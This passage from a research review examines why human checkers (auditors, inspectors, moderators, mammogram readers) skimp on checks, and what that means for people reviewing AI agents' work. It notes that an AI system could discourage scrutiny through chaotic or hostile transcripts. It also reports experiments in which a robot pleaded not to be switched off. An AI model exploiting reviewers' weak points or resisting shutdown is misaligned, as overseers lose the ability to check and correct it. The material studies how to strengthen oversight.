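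Part of the explanation could be that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target. Suppose a blurry shape is five times as likely to appear in a picture that contains a weapon as in one that doesn't. If half of all pictures contain weapons, a picture with the shape has an 83 percent chance of containing one. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 5 percent. A searcher who reports the shape in the first case but not in the second could be reasoning well. In safety work, though, a missed weapon usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so a 5 percent chance may be worth reporting.

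After many empty pictures, people may also learn to stop searching before they have looked everywhere, and then miss a target they would easily have seen. This is the mistake that most resembles taking a shortcut. An overseer who stopped reading an agent's log early would never scroll down to an odd command, whereas one with a stricter threshold would see the command and let it pass.

According to the summary of eye-tracking studies in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), searchers often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one. Stopping the search early can't fully explain why people miss rare targets more often, because this also happens in continuously moving displays, where there is no separate picture to give up on. *Activation thresholds,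 not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in those displays to a change in how much evidence people need to identify a target.

Dewis and colleagues suggest that distraction matters more than either. They had 60 people each search 1,420 online displays for a letter T among 15 Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some participants and in 50 percent for the others. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Adding target frequency to a statistical model that already included mind-wandering did little to improve its predictions. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind-wandering fully explains the low-prevalence effect, since some of their comparisons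 were close and two decades of research also point to other causes.

Some of the reported mind-wandering may also have been a result of missing the target, not a cause. People in the rare-target group reported more mind-wandering than the other group on displays that contained a target, but not clearly more on displays without one. They couldn't have known in advance which kind was coming, so their minds should have wandered equally before both. Finding a T may have made people feel they had been paying attention, while missing one gave them no such reassurance. The estimates for the two kinds of display overlap a little, so the difference might also be chance.

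If people miss rare targets partly because they aren't trying, rewards should help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But a target's frequency still affected performance more than its reward did. This suggests that low motivation causes some misses, but that rewards won't eliminate the rest.

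### What changes outside the laboratory

Dewis and colleagues paid each participant £12, less than a penny per display, whether or not they found the targets. Someone who stops looking early in such an experiment loses no money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this point about experiments in which people use AI and check too little. Participants may trust the AI too much, or they may have judged correctly that mistakes don't matter in an experiment, and the published results can't show which. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI is wrong.

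The paper also calculates how the difference would affect a worker's time. In its example, a worker who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. A laboratory participant saves the 12 minutes without having to deal with the defects.

Accounts from ordinary AI use suggest that stakes do matter. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked an agent's work less when the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Some had decided not to evaluate low-priority work, while others checked less without deciding to. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections, so they don't measure how many errors people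 missed.

Higher stakes don't necessarily remove the low-prevalence effect. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss even very dangerous hazards more often when they are rare, although nobody in a laboratory is at risk of a crash. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so professional training and duty don't eliminate it. These findings don't establish whether professionals miss targets because they dislike the work.

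Laboratory sessions are also short. Kool and colleagues' card task took less than an hour, so it can't show what happens after six months of reviewing the same queue. Overseers might get used to the work and mind it less, or become so familiar with it that they stop reading. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, but an employee who dislikes checking may only be able to avoid it by doing it badly.

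Researchers may exclude the participants most relevant to oversight. Dewis and colleagues excluded seven of their 71 participants for spending more than a minute on a single display, and four more for answering in under a quarter of a second more than five times. This is a normal precaution in a study of visual search, since these participants may not have been searching. In a study of oversight, wandering off or clicking too soon to have read anything would be among the main results.

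## Experiments on disgust, awkwardness and unease

The clearest experimental evidence that discomfort makes people cut checks short comes from auditing, where the discomfort is social. Junior auditors, usually in their early twenties, spend much of their time asking a client's senior managers for documents and explanations. Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, staged this situation to test whether awkwardness would stop people from asking. Researchers who simulated content moderation, or had machines protest at their treatment, were mostly studying other questions, so their results provide less evidence about checking.

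### Questioning an older manager

The participants were master's students in accounting who had worked at least one busy season in auditing. Each played a junior auditor and had to resolve differences between a client's records and its customers' replies on confirmation forms. The client's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts, had information that might help, and each participant decided whether to ask for it. Some participants had a controller of similar age and knowledge, some had an older and more experienced one, and some had an older one who also tried to undermine their confidence. According to the Isenberg School of Management, where Bennett taught, a former chief financial officer and a recently retired accountant played managers.

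*The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants, reports that when participants could question the controller face to face, 83 percent of those with a peer did so, compared with 35 percent of those with an older controller. Other participants could ask by email instead, and 69 percent of those with an older controller did.

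Reluctance to have an awkward conversation explains why fewer people questioned the older controller, and why email helped, better than trust or convenience does. People may have trusted someone so experienced to have got the records right, but the controller was just as experienced by email, and email closed 34 percentage points of the 48-point gap. Writing a message is less trouble than going to a meeting, but most people were willing to go to a meeting with a peer. The groups were probably small, because all the meetings had to fit into a day and a half, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

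In the model that includes discomfort, dread of a conversation is a one-time burden, like that of opening a violent video. Changing how the question reached the controller restored many of the missing checks with no change in pay.

The controller's rudeness made no further difference. In the intimidating version, the controller might remark that the matter was too simple to need a question. If the controller made such remarks only in the meeting, people who had already decided not to go never heard them and were avoiding only what they expected. That expectation had some basis, since every junior auditor Bennett and Hatfield surveyed had been in a meeting where the client seemed annoyed by the interruption.

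About half of the participants who didn't collect all the evidence wrote up their findings vaguely or inappropriately, which would make it harder for a reviewer to notice the gap. They may not have meant to hide it, since someone who never asked a question has no exact answer to record, but the effect on the reviewer is the same. Similarly, an overseer could write that an AI system's behaviour "appears consistent with expectations" after a thorough investigation or after none.

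### Suspecting a problem and leaving it alone

University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* (2025) describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus. Auditors, especially young ones, considered clients riskier when the clients answered slowly, sent disorganised evidence, made themselves hard to reach or became aggressive. Yet they scrutinised these clients less. This suggests that they didn't skip checks out of trust, because auditors who trusted a client should have rated it as low-risk.

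When the auditors didn't have to deal with uncooperative clients directly, they still considered the clients riskier but no longer held back. Ricci thinks young auditors are anxious about following up their suspicions. But difficult clients also take up more time, so an auditor who never meets them avoids delays as well as unpleasantness. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against trust as the explanation than against time pressure.

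In another experiment by Ricci and Rimkus, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected that this would discourage scrutiny, even though it looked suspicious. An AI system could discourage scrutiny in a similar way without planning to. If reviewers skim hostile or chaotic transcripts, they will miss more of the faults in them.

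Choosing more suspicious overseers may not solve the problem. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) summarises two studies in which Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield compared how well auditors recognise risks with how readily they act on them. One study examined auditors' natural attention to risk and tolerance of it, while the other put auditors into contrasting frames of mind. In both, the mindset that best helped auditors recognise a problem differed from the one that best helped them act. Blum and Hatfield suggest that this is because vigilant people also notice risks to themselves, such as a supervisor's disapproval. By the same reasoning, a nervous reviewer might be quick to spot an odd command in an agent's log but reluctant to delay a launch over it.

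Rudeness did matter in a later experiment, reported in *Rudeness is hurting auditors' ability to protect the public* (Mokhtar, 2025). 114 experienced auditors read about an auditor's meeting with a client, then said how likely they would be to challenge the client's preferred figure for a fall in the value of its stock, which rested on weak assumptions. Those who read about a rude client said they were less likely to challenge it. Only these auditors may have responded to rudeness because they were deciding whether to press an objection after learning how the client behaved, whereas Bennett and Hatfield's participants were deciding whether to start a conversation. The auditors were also predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary case, and they might be braver or more timid in a real one.

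Mokhtar attributes the effect to emotional distress that interferes with judgement. That would mean the auditors were trying to check the figure but doing it badly, rather than avoiding the task. But their willingness to challenge the figure largely returned when the researchers encouraged active coping, such as bringing in a senior colleague. Venting or trying to accept the situation had no clear benefit. A senior colleague spares the auditor from facing the client alone, so this result fits avoidance at least as well as impaired judgement.

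Email has drawbacks as a remedy. *Staff auditors' proclivity for computer-mediated communication with clients* (Bennett and Hatfield, 2018) found that auditors communicating electronically asked for more documents but asked fewer questions, including follow-ups. They also missed body language, and auditors who could see a controller's nonverbal signs of deception were more sceptical. But *The Influence of Communication Medium on Professional Skepticism in Auditor-Client Interactions* (Hawkins, 2025) found that auditors were more sceptical by email than by chat, by video or in person. These findings may be compatible, because an auditor can ask fewer questions and still be more sceptical of the answers.

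*Effects of Experiential and Reflective Interventions on Novice Auditor Selection*, a dissertation on the same problem, reports initial findings that practising the conversation through role-play, similar to that used in large accounting firms' training, may make novices more inhibited. Asking them to take the client's perspective first didn't improve their choices either.

Someone reading an AI agent's transcript doesn't have to face a controller. The auditing experiments apply more directly to conversations the reviewer may need to have afterward, such as asking an experienced engineer to explain a strange result or telling a product team that its system isn't ready. A reviewer may avoid these conversations even after reading every line of the transcript.

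### Disturbing images

Psychologists study content moderation by giving members of the public a short version of the job. Participants look at graphic images, usually while making decisions about them. Researchers measure the effect on participants' mood and count intrusions, which are involuntary memories of the images.

*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (*Current Psychology*, 2026) reports three experiments on whether thinking about what an image means makes the work more distressing. In the first, 222 people judged either the content of images or their composition. Those who judged the content had fewer intrusions and rated them as less unwanted and less intense. The second repeated this comparison with 225 people and found no difference. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or only looked. The mood of those who only looked worsened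 more, but there were no other differences. The researchers concluded that decisions about content don't contribute to the harm of content moderation.

The experiments give no sign that moderators could protect themselves by judging images superficially, as they could if distress came from working out what an image means. Much of the distress may instead come from simply seeing the image. In the extended model, aversion to seeing the image could stop people from opening the item but wouldn't make them check it less carefully once they had.

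The experiments can't confirm this, because judging composition also requires a person to look closely. The researchers also assigned each participant's task, so the comparison doesn't show what moderators do when they can decide how closely to look. More importantly, the reported outcomes (intrusions, anxiety and negative mood) measure distress, not whether people looked away, hurried or made more mistakes.

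In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested a technique that some guides recommend to journalists and others who handle traumatic images. The viewer imagines a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. In a moderation simulation with 202 people, the technique had no detectable effect on mood, anxiety, or the number or intensity of intrusive thoughts. This is a good reason not to rely on the technique, but the experiment doesn't show whether the people using it checked the images properly.

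Measuring moderators' distress doesn't show how well they check, because they can feel less distress by checking less carefully. Suppose two moderators each review 100 images, 20 of which break the rules. One looks at every image, finds 19 of the violations and has six intrusive memories that evening. The other glances at the images, finds 14 and has two intrusive memories. The second moderator would appear to be coping better in a study that measured only distress, despite missing six violations to the first moderator's one. Blurring the images creates a similar uncertainty, since it may protect moderators by hiding what they need to see.

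Measuring speed alone also wouldn't show whether moderators avoid disturbing images, because some violations are more obvious than others. A photograph of a killing may take a second to classify, while a borderline insult may take a minute. A fair comparison would use disturbing and mild images whose violations are equally hard to spot, and would count the misses in each group. It would also have to let participants move on whenever they liked, because a fixed viewing time would remove one of the easiest shortcuts, moving on early.

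### Unease with lifelike machines

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect likeness makes them seem eerie. People warm to them again only when the likeness is nearly complete. Mori called this drop in warmth the uncanny valley. His idea concerned bodies and movement, so it doesn't apply directly to a transcript. An agent's written reasoning may be eerie in a looser sense, but that could make a reader examine it more closely.

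In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) tested how people respond to an animated character that seemed to suffer. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram instructed volunteers to give another person, the "learner", electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this, and in one version 65 percent continued to the highest voltage despite screams of protest. In the virtual version, all participants knew the learner was computer-generated. They read out words for the learner to match, and after each wrong answer they turned up the voltage and pressed a button. The full session called for 20 shocks.

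Twenty-three participants saw and heard the learner, a woman who grew more distressed and demanded to stop. Six of them quit before the 20th shock, and 12, including those six, said they had wanted to. Another 11 participants saw only the learner's answers, as text, and no protests. All 11 gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. Five of the 12 people in the first group who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, but that didn't clearly account for the difference. A more serious limitation is that the groups differed both in whether they could see and hear the learner and in whether she protested. Slater and colleagues describe the assignment to groups as arbitrary, which may not mean random.

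These participants were uneasy but did not rush. After one question near the end, the learner stared at them without answering. The rules counted silence as a wrong answer, but people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling it wrong, compared with seven seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again. Two participants stressed the correct answers when reading the words aloud, hoping to help her. Stressing the answers is closer to a shortcut than waiting is, because the session would look complete even though the memory test was no longer fair. A red-teamer could do something similar by choosing milder prompts than the assignment calls for.

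In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) use this experiment to help explain why some red-teamers report guilt even though they know they are talking to a model. They add that the text-only participants showed signs of stress too. The heart-rate evidence for this is weak, because the text group's average rose from about 78 beats a minute at rest to 82 as the task began, but was back to about 79 by the end. Starting any unfamiliar task could have caused that rise. Among participants who saw and heard the learner, the average rose from 70 to 74 and then to 78.

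Another experiment tested whether people would switch off a robot that objected. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. A voice then told the participants that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot called out, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who tried to switch it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after the plea, and about five seconds without one.

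Some of those who left the robot on felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its wishes. Others were curious or surprised, worried about doing something wrong, or pointed out that they'd had a choice. They broke no rule by leaving it on, so they are only partly comparable to an overseer whose job is to shut a system down. People may behave differently when instructed. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant followed orders to give a robot the maximum electric shock, despite feeling uncomfortable, and another in which everyone smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to.

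The robot's earlier manner also affected how long people hesitated, though not in the way the researchers expected. The robot joked and talked about itself in half the sessions and kept to the task in the other half. Among people who heard the plea and then tried to switch the robot off, those with the task-focused robot hesitated for 14 seconds on average, compared with six seconds for those with the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot as businesslike. A language model that produced a plea after a morning of plain progress reports might have a similar effect. But hesitation varied widely in the task-focused group, so a few very slow people may have raised the average, and the researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the result.

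Neither experiment asked people to inspect a machine's work. Someone could read every line of an agent's transcript and still hesitate to switch the agent off, or switch it off at once to avoid reading any more. The machines also differed from the ones most AI overseers deal with. A language model's plea would usually reach the overseer only as text, but Slater and colleagues' text-only learner never protested, and Horstmann and colleagues' robot had a body and protested aloud. These experiments therefore don't test whether strange or distressed-sounding output makes reviewers check less, which is the part of the hypothesis about eeriness. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers transcripts with the same planted faults, adding expressions of distress to half of the transcripts, and comparing how many faults reviewers find in each half.

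## Records of inspectors and screeners at work

Food-safety inspectors cite fewer violations the longer they have already spent inspecting that day, and fewer still when a visit is likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found both patterns in the work records of American inspectors, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Unlike mistakes in many laboratory studies, these inspectors' mistakes had real consequences, but such records contain little about why an inspector stopped looking.

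### Restaurant inspections

The data cover 12,017 visits by 86 inspectors to 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. Inspectors worked alone and mostly made one to three visits a day. On average, a visit lasted about an hour and the inspector recorded 2.4 violations.

Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors recorded 3.73 percent fewer violations at a visit for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. The study compared each inspector's visits to the same business on different dates, so differences between strict and lenient inspectors, or between clean and dirty kitchens, can't explain the result. It also adjusted for the month and year, the time of day, the type of inspection, the inspector's experience and how often the business had been inspected before. An earlier version of the paper, *Assessing the Quality of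 Quality Assessment* (2017), counted visits instead of hours and found 3.15 percent fewer violations with each further visit.

Inspectors recorded about 5 percent fewer violations on visits that risked running late. Ibanez and Toffel counted a visit as at risk if its starting time plus the length of the business's previous inspection fell after the inspector's average finishing time. When an inspector has already spent two hours inspecting and then starts such a visit, the effects of the earlier work and the likely late finish together reduce recorded violations by about 12 percent, or roughly one violation every three or four visits.

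Businesses whose visits risked running late had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. Inspectors therefore did not produce the pattern by leaving the cleanest places until last.

Kitchens visited later may really have been cleaner because someone had warned them, and this is harder to rule out. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021) reports that the same establishments received 21 percent more demerits when inspectors came to them first than when they came later, and attributes the difference to surprise. Inspectors told Ibanez and Toffel that kitchens tend to get dirtier during the day as they serve more customers. That may be true of an ordinary day, but a call from the restaurant next door could still prompt a quick clean.

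### Tiredness or the wish to finish

Ibanez and Toffel attribute the effect of earlier hours of inspecting to tiredness, and the effect of late visits to inspectors wanting to go home. Their statistical model includes both, so it can compare visits that follow the same amount of inspecting but differ in whether they might run past the inspector's usual finishing time. Tiredness from earlier inspections shouldn't explain a difference between such visits.

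However, the model doesn't count the hours inspectors spend driving, answering emails and attending meetings. Someone starting a visit at half past three has usually been at work longer than someone starting at eleven, and the main analysis adjusted only for broad periods of the day. When Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for each hour separately in the working paper, the late-visit effect was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the overlap between late hours and late visits. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that the data can't fully separate the effect of wanting to finish from the effect of a long day.

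Visit length may help distinguish fatigue from a wish to leave. A tired inspector might find fewer violations per hour, while one who wanted to leave could work at the normal rate and stop sooner. Each hour of earlier inspecting made visits 3.1 percent shorter and reduced violations per hour by 1.9 percent. Late visits were 4.3 percent shorter, with an estimated 1.6 percent reduction in violations per hour that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Because the two reductions are so close, it is unclear whether late visits and earlier inspecting affect violations per hour differently.

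The kinds of violation that inspectors missed fit the explanation somewhat better. On late visits, inspectors recorded about 6 percent fewer noncritical violations, such as improper use of gloves, but there was no clear change in the critical ones that lead more directly to food poisoning. Earlier hours of inspecting reduced the number recorded of both kinds, by 4.3 and 2.9 percent. An inspector deciding what to skip would probably start with the minor items, while a tired one would probably miss some of each. The shortfall on late visits also grew with the expected delay, reaching about 10 percent on visits likely to overrun by more than an hour and a half.

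Chan (2015), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found a similar pattern among emergency doctors, who accept fewer patients near the end of a shift. They also spend less time on the patients they accept then, which raises the cost of care. These effects vary with how much a doctor's shift overlaps with the next doctor's, which tiredness alone wouldn't predict. Chan estimates that, in the hour after their work would normally finish, doctors are willing to spend hospital resources worth eight times their market wage to preserve their free time.

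An inspector who enjoys examining kitchens may still want to finish in time to collect a child from school, and the health departments in the study discouraged overtime. The late-visit effect therefore fits mainly under the rival explanation of too little time or reward, rather than overseer aversion. Still, it suggests that trained inspectors check less when they have a reason to stop, even if they could continue. Dislike of the work could be such a reason, but the study didn't test whether it was.

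Tiredness and dislike may also work together. Ibanez and Toffel expected tired inspectors to avoid unpleasant tasks, such as checking storage in a walk-in freezer, and arguments with staff who dispute a violation. If so, inspectors would put up with these things until they got tired, and both explanations would be partly right.

### The previous kitchen

What inspectors found at one business affected how they inspected the next. Each violation they found at one business increased the number they found at the next by about 1.7 percent. If the previous business had clearly deteriorated, with at least two more violations than at its last inspection, they found about 8 percent more violations at the next. A clear improvement had no detectable effect.

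Inspectors' visits were hardly any longer, so these extra violations came mostly from citing more per hour. Tiredness doesn't easily explain the effect, since Ibanez and Toffel found it about as strong when a night separated two consecutive visits as when both were on the same day. The effect faded over the following two visits.

They suggest that a bad inspection puts inspectors in a sterner mood or leads them to expect more violations elsewhere. If expectation is the cause, the result resembles the low-prevalence effect, because inspectors look harder after finding many violations and less hard after finding few. An overseer who has just read ten faultless transcripts might skim the eleventh for the same reason. The result also complicates a simple theory of aversion, since a dirty kitchen with resentful staff was probably the less pleasant visit, yet inspectors were stricter afterwards.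 They may still have hurried through the dirty kitchen itself.

When inspectors returned to a business, they cited about 11 percent fewer violations than on their first visit, although they stayed about 8 percent longer. They may have found it awkward to cite someone they knew, as the junior auditors found it awkward to question an older manager. But they may also have spent the extra time giving advice, or the business may have fixed the earlier violations.

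Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if the effect of the previous business were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Their calculation that this could reduce hospitalisations for food poisoning by 44 percent is much less certain, because it relies on a link between violations and illness from a study of Los Angeles restaurants that had to display their hygiene grades. Displayed grades can also steer customers away from dirty restaurants, so the same number of extra citations might prevent fewer illnesses where grades are not displayed.

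### Hand hygiene over a shift

Hospital staff also skip required hand cleaning more often as a shift goes on. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It was about 43 percent in the first hour and 35 percent in the last, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US health agency, also titled *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015).

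Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds* explains that units on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the workers' electronic badges. This let the hospitals measure shortcuts directly, which is unusual. A food inspector who cites no violations may have looked carefully and found none, but a nurse who never uses the dispenser has skipped hand cleaning. Failing eyesight or poor judgement can't explain the omission, although a tired nurse may forget.

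Staff who had more time off between shifts complied more often on their next shift, especially if they had ended the previous one with low compliance. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline in compliance to fatigue, which fits this pattern. But compliance also fell more steeply when the work was more intense, which suggests time pressure. Time off might also make people more patient with a dull chore, so recovery after rest doesn't rule out dislike.

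Part of the decline may reflect the time of day. In a later study of 10 hospitals, *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*, median compliance peaked at 50 percent between 6 and 7 a.m. and was lowest, at 38 percent, at 5 p.m. A 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. shift would start near the peak and end soon after the low point. Workload alone doesn't explain this pattern, because staff had the most occasions to clean their hands at about 10 a.m.

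### A trial with 1.2 million women

The strongest evidence against a steady decline in checking comes from breast screening in England. Two trained readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They usually work through batches of about 35 women in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will perform worst on the same women at the end of the batch.

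Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the simple remedy of having the second reader go through the batch backwards. A woman near the end of the batch for the first reader would then be near the start for the second. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches to the same order or opposite orders for the two readers. The trial included 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women.

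Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they read in the same order, and the programme recalled 4.14 and 4.17 percent respectively. The two readers disagreed about equally often either way. At most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the results were similar at the 16 centres where the software hid it.

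The remedy could have failed for other reasons, such as readers having different weaknesses, so these results don't prove that attention stayed constant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore also looked at individual readers. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first, but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent, so the later recalls included fewer false alarms.

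A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for attention to fail, but many readers go straight on to another batch. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also included cancers found in the three years after screening. They found no statistically significant decline in detection, while recalls fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent and average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

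A small decline in detection is still possible. In the English study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' best estimate was that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2 percent for every five additional women, or about 4 percent over 100 women. The plausible range ran from a slight improvement to a fall of about 11 percent. They concluded that attention held up, but they also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists that found a similar fall, 5 percent over the first 100 women, and treated it as some evidence that attention declined. Both falls are smaller than the one in Mackworth's clock test.

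These mammogram readers would have failed one of the tests that Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI oversight. They spent a quarter less time on each woman's mammogram and judged more women healthy, which would look like growing carelessness. For the food inspectors, shorter visits did go with fewer recorded violations. One possible reason for the difference is that the whole mammogram is on the screen from the start, whereas an inspector who leaves early may never open the freezer. Reading a long agent transcript is more like inspecting a restaurant, because a reader who stops halfway can't notice a fault on the last page.

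### Why trained readers may hold up

Unlike Mackworth's participants, mammogram readers can spend longer on a difficult image and take a break when they want one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that readers care more about finding cancers than volunteers care about finding a signal for an experimenter.

A small study of airport baggage screeners suggests that pace matters. One group worked for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to 60 minutes and choose when to take a break. Researchers counted misses using simulated weapons and explosives mixed in with the real bags. The two groups detected similar shares of these, and the screeners who could choose when to stop felt more engaged. But detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly. With only 22 screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

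Experience may help too. Expert readers can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal, so a shorter search may reduce their accuracy less than a novice's. They also seem to start a session very cautiously, recalling women with only slight signs of cancer. As they become less cautious, the women they stop recalling are mostly healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that Norwegian readers may have missed a few more cancers because they started with a different threshold for recall.

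English mammogram readers also get feedback on their performance. They must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and compare their results with their peers', and their centres hold monthly reviews of cancers that appeared between screenings. This feedback may be preventing a decline, as in Mackworth's experiment. However, all the readers in the trial worked under this system, so the trial can't show how much difference it makes. People who found the work unbearable may also have left before the trial began.

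The result may not extend even to other breast scans. A standard mammogram has four views, while a newer three-dimensional scan has hundreds and is more mentally taxing. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a study suggesting that fatigue affects readers of these newer scans differently depending on their experience. A person approving an AI agent's commands usually has little training for the task and may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

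### What the records leave out

Mammogram readers' recalls fell by more than a quarter within half an hour, but the cancer results show that most of this fall was in false alarms. Without those results, the fall could suggest that the readers had become much worse. Ibanez and Toffel had no similar way to check the food inspectors. They assume that inspectors miss violations but never invent them, because a citation requires evidence. This is reasonable for a broken sink but less certain for a borderline case of poor cleaning, where a less strict inspector might sometimes be right.

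Even the cancer records are incomplete. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 caused symptoms within three years. Some of these were probably visible on the original mammogram, but others may have grown since, and the records don't separate the two.

None of the three main studies measured how people felt about the work. The researchers inferred tiredness from hours worked or cases read, but boredom and irritation can build up over the same hours. Comparing individual checks in food-safety records could provide a better test. If inspectors late in the day skipped checking the freezer more often than they skipped an equally long check in a warm office, dislike would be a better explanation than tiredness alone. Ibanez and Toffel, however, separated violations only by how serious they were.

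The inspectors' reports also gave managers no sign that inspectors were finding less. Besides listing violations, inspectors could add written comments, and these were no shorter late in the day or on visits that risked running late. A manager would therefore see each listed violation explained as fully as usual, even if the list was incomplete.

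## What auditors report about skipped audit steps

Many auditors admit to signing for checks they didn't do. In one British survey of newly qualified accountants, about twice as many blamed tight time budgets as blamed boring work. Answers like these give the auditors' own reasons for skipping checks, which inspection records lack. But auditors have good reason to understate how often they skip checks, and to give a respectable excuse.

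### Signing off a step

*Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) describes how large accounting firms organise an audit. A manager or partner approves an audit programme, which lists the tests, and a time budget, which sets the hours for them. Junior staff do most of the tests and sign off each step on the programme as they finish it. The partner then gives an opinion on the company's accounts, relying largely on work others have signed off.

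The audit partner can compare the hours staff report with the budget but has no similar measure of how well they worked, so an overrun is easier to notice than a skipped test. Someone managing people who oversee AI has the same problem, because a log of approvals shows what they approved but not how carefully they reviewed it.

Researchers define premature sign-off as signing for a required audit step that no other step covers, without completing the work or noting the omission. The definition excludes an auditor who skips a step but writes "not done, amounts too small to matter", because a manager can read the note and disagree.

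Other shortcuts leave part of the check in place. An auditor who asks why sales fell might accept an explanation that doesn't account for the fall. An auditor who is supposed to test 25 invoices might test only 15, or might replace an invoice that lacks supporting paperwork with one that has it. Replacing the invoice hides the missing paperwork that the test is meant to find.

Pierce and Sweeney asked about these shortcuts in a 1999 survey of auditors in their second or third year of training at four of the five largest firms in Ireland. The table gives the share of the 130 respondents who admitted taking each one "sometimes" or more often.

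| Shortcut | Admitted at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Accepting a weak explanation from the client | 43% |
| Reviewing the client's documents superficially | 43% |
| Choosing less troublesome items for a sample | 36% |
| Relying too much on the client's own work | 31% |
| Copying last year's documentation without checking for changes | 29% |
| Signing off a step prematurely | 24% |
| Cutting the sample size without noting it | 15% |

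The companies being audited see little of this step-skipping. For *Audit Quality Threatening Behaviours*, Sweeney and Pierce interviewed 18 senior finance staff at seven listed Irish companies, half of whom had been auditors. One former auditor called choosing convenient sample items "the oldest trick in the book". Another interviewee was certain that auditors hadn't really read some of the documents they had asked for. But most thought they had little chance of proving a shortcut, since they didn't know how many items the auditors were supposed to test. They were also reluctant to report one because doing so could mean more audit work for them.

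Some interviewees pointed out that a trainee who accepts a weak explanation may not know enough to see that it is weak. Accepting it would then be a mistake due to inexperience rather than a shortcut, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How far to trust the admissions

Premature sign-off is harder to excuse as inexperience, and auditors seem more reluctant to admit it. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 72 percent said they had done it, two-thirds of them only rarely, while 94 percent said it happened among auditors in general. Twenty-four percent said they did it "sometimes" or more often, compared with 60 percent who said the same of others.

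Researchers often treat people's reports about their colleagues as a better guide to their own conduct than their reports about themselves, which would put the true figure nearer 60 percent. But auditors may really believe that their colleagues skip steps more often than they do, and Pierce and Sweeney note that this belief could pressure them to do the same. The two questions also aren't quite equivalent. Someone who never skips a step but shares an office with one person who does could truthfully answer that auditors sometimes do it.

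The way the firms distributed the survey may have made trainees cautious. Replies were anonymous and went straight to the researchers, but the questionnaires arrived through the firms' internal mail, and a partner in each office emailed a reminder to respond.

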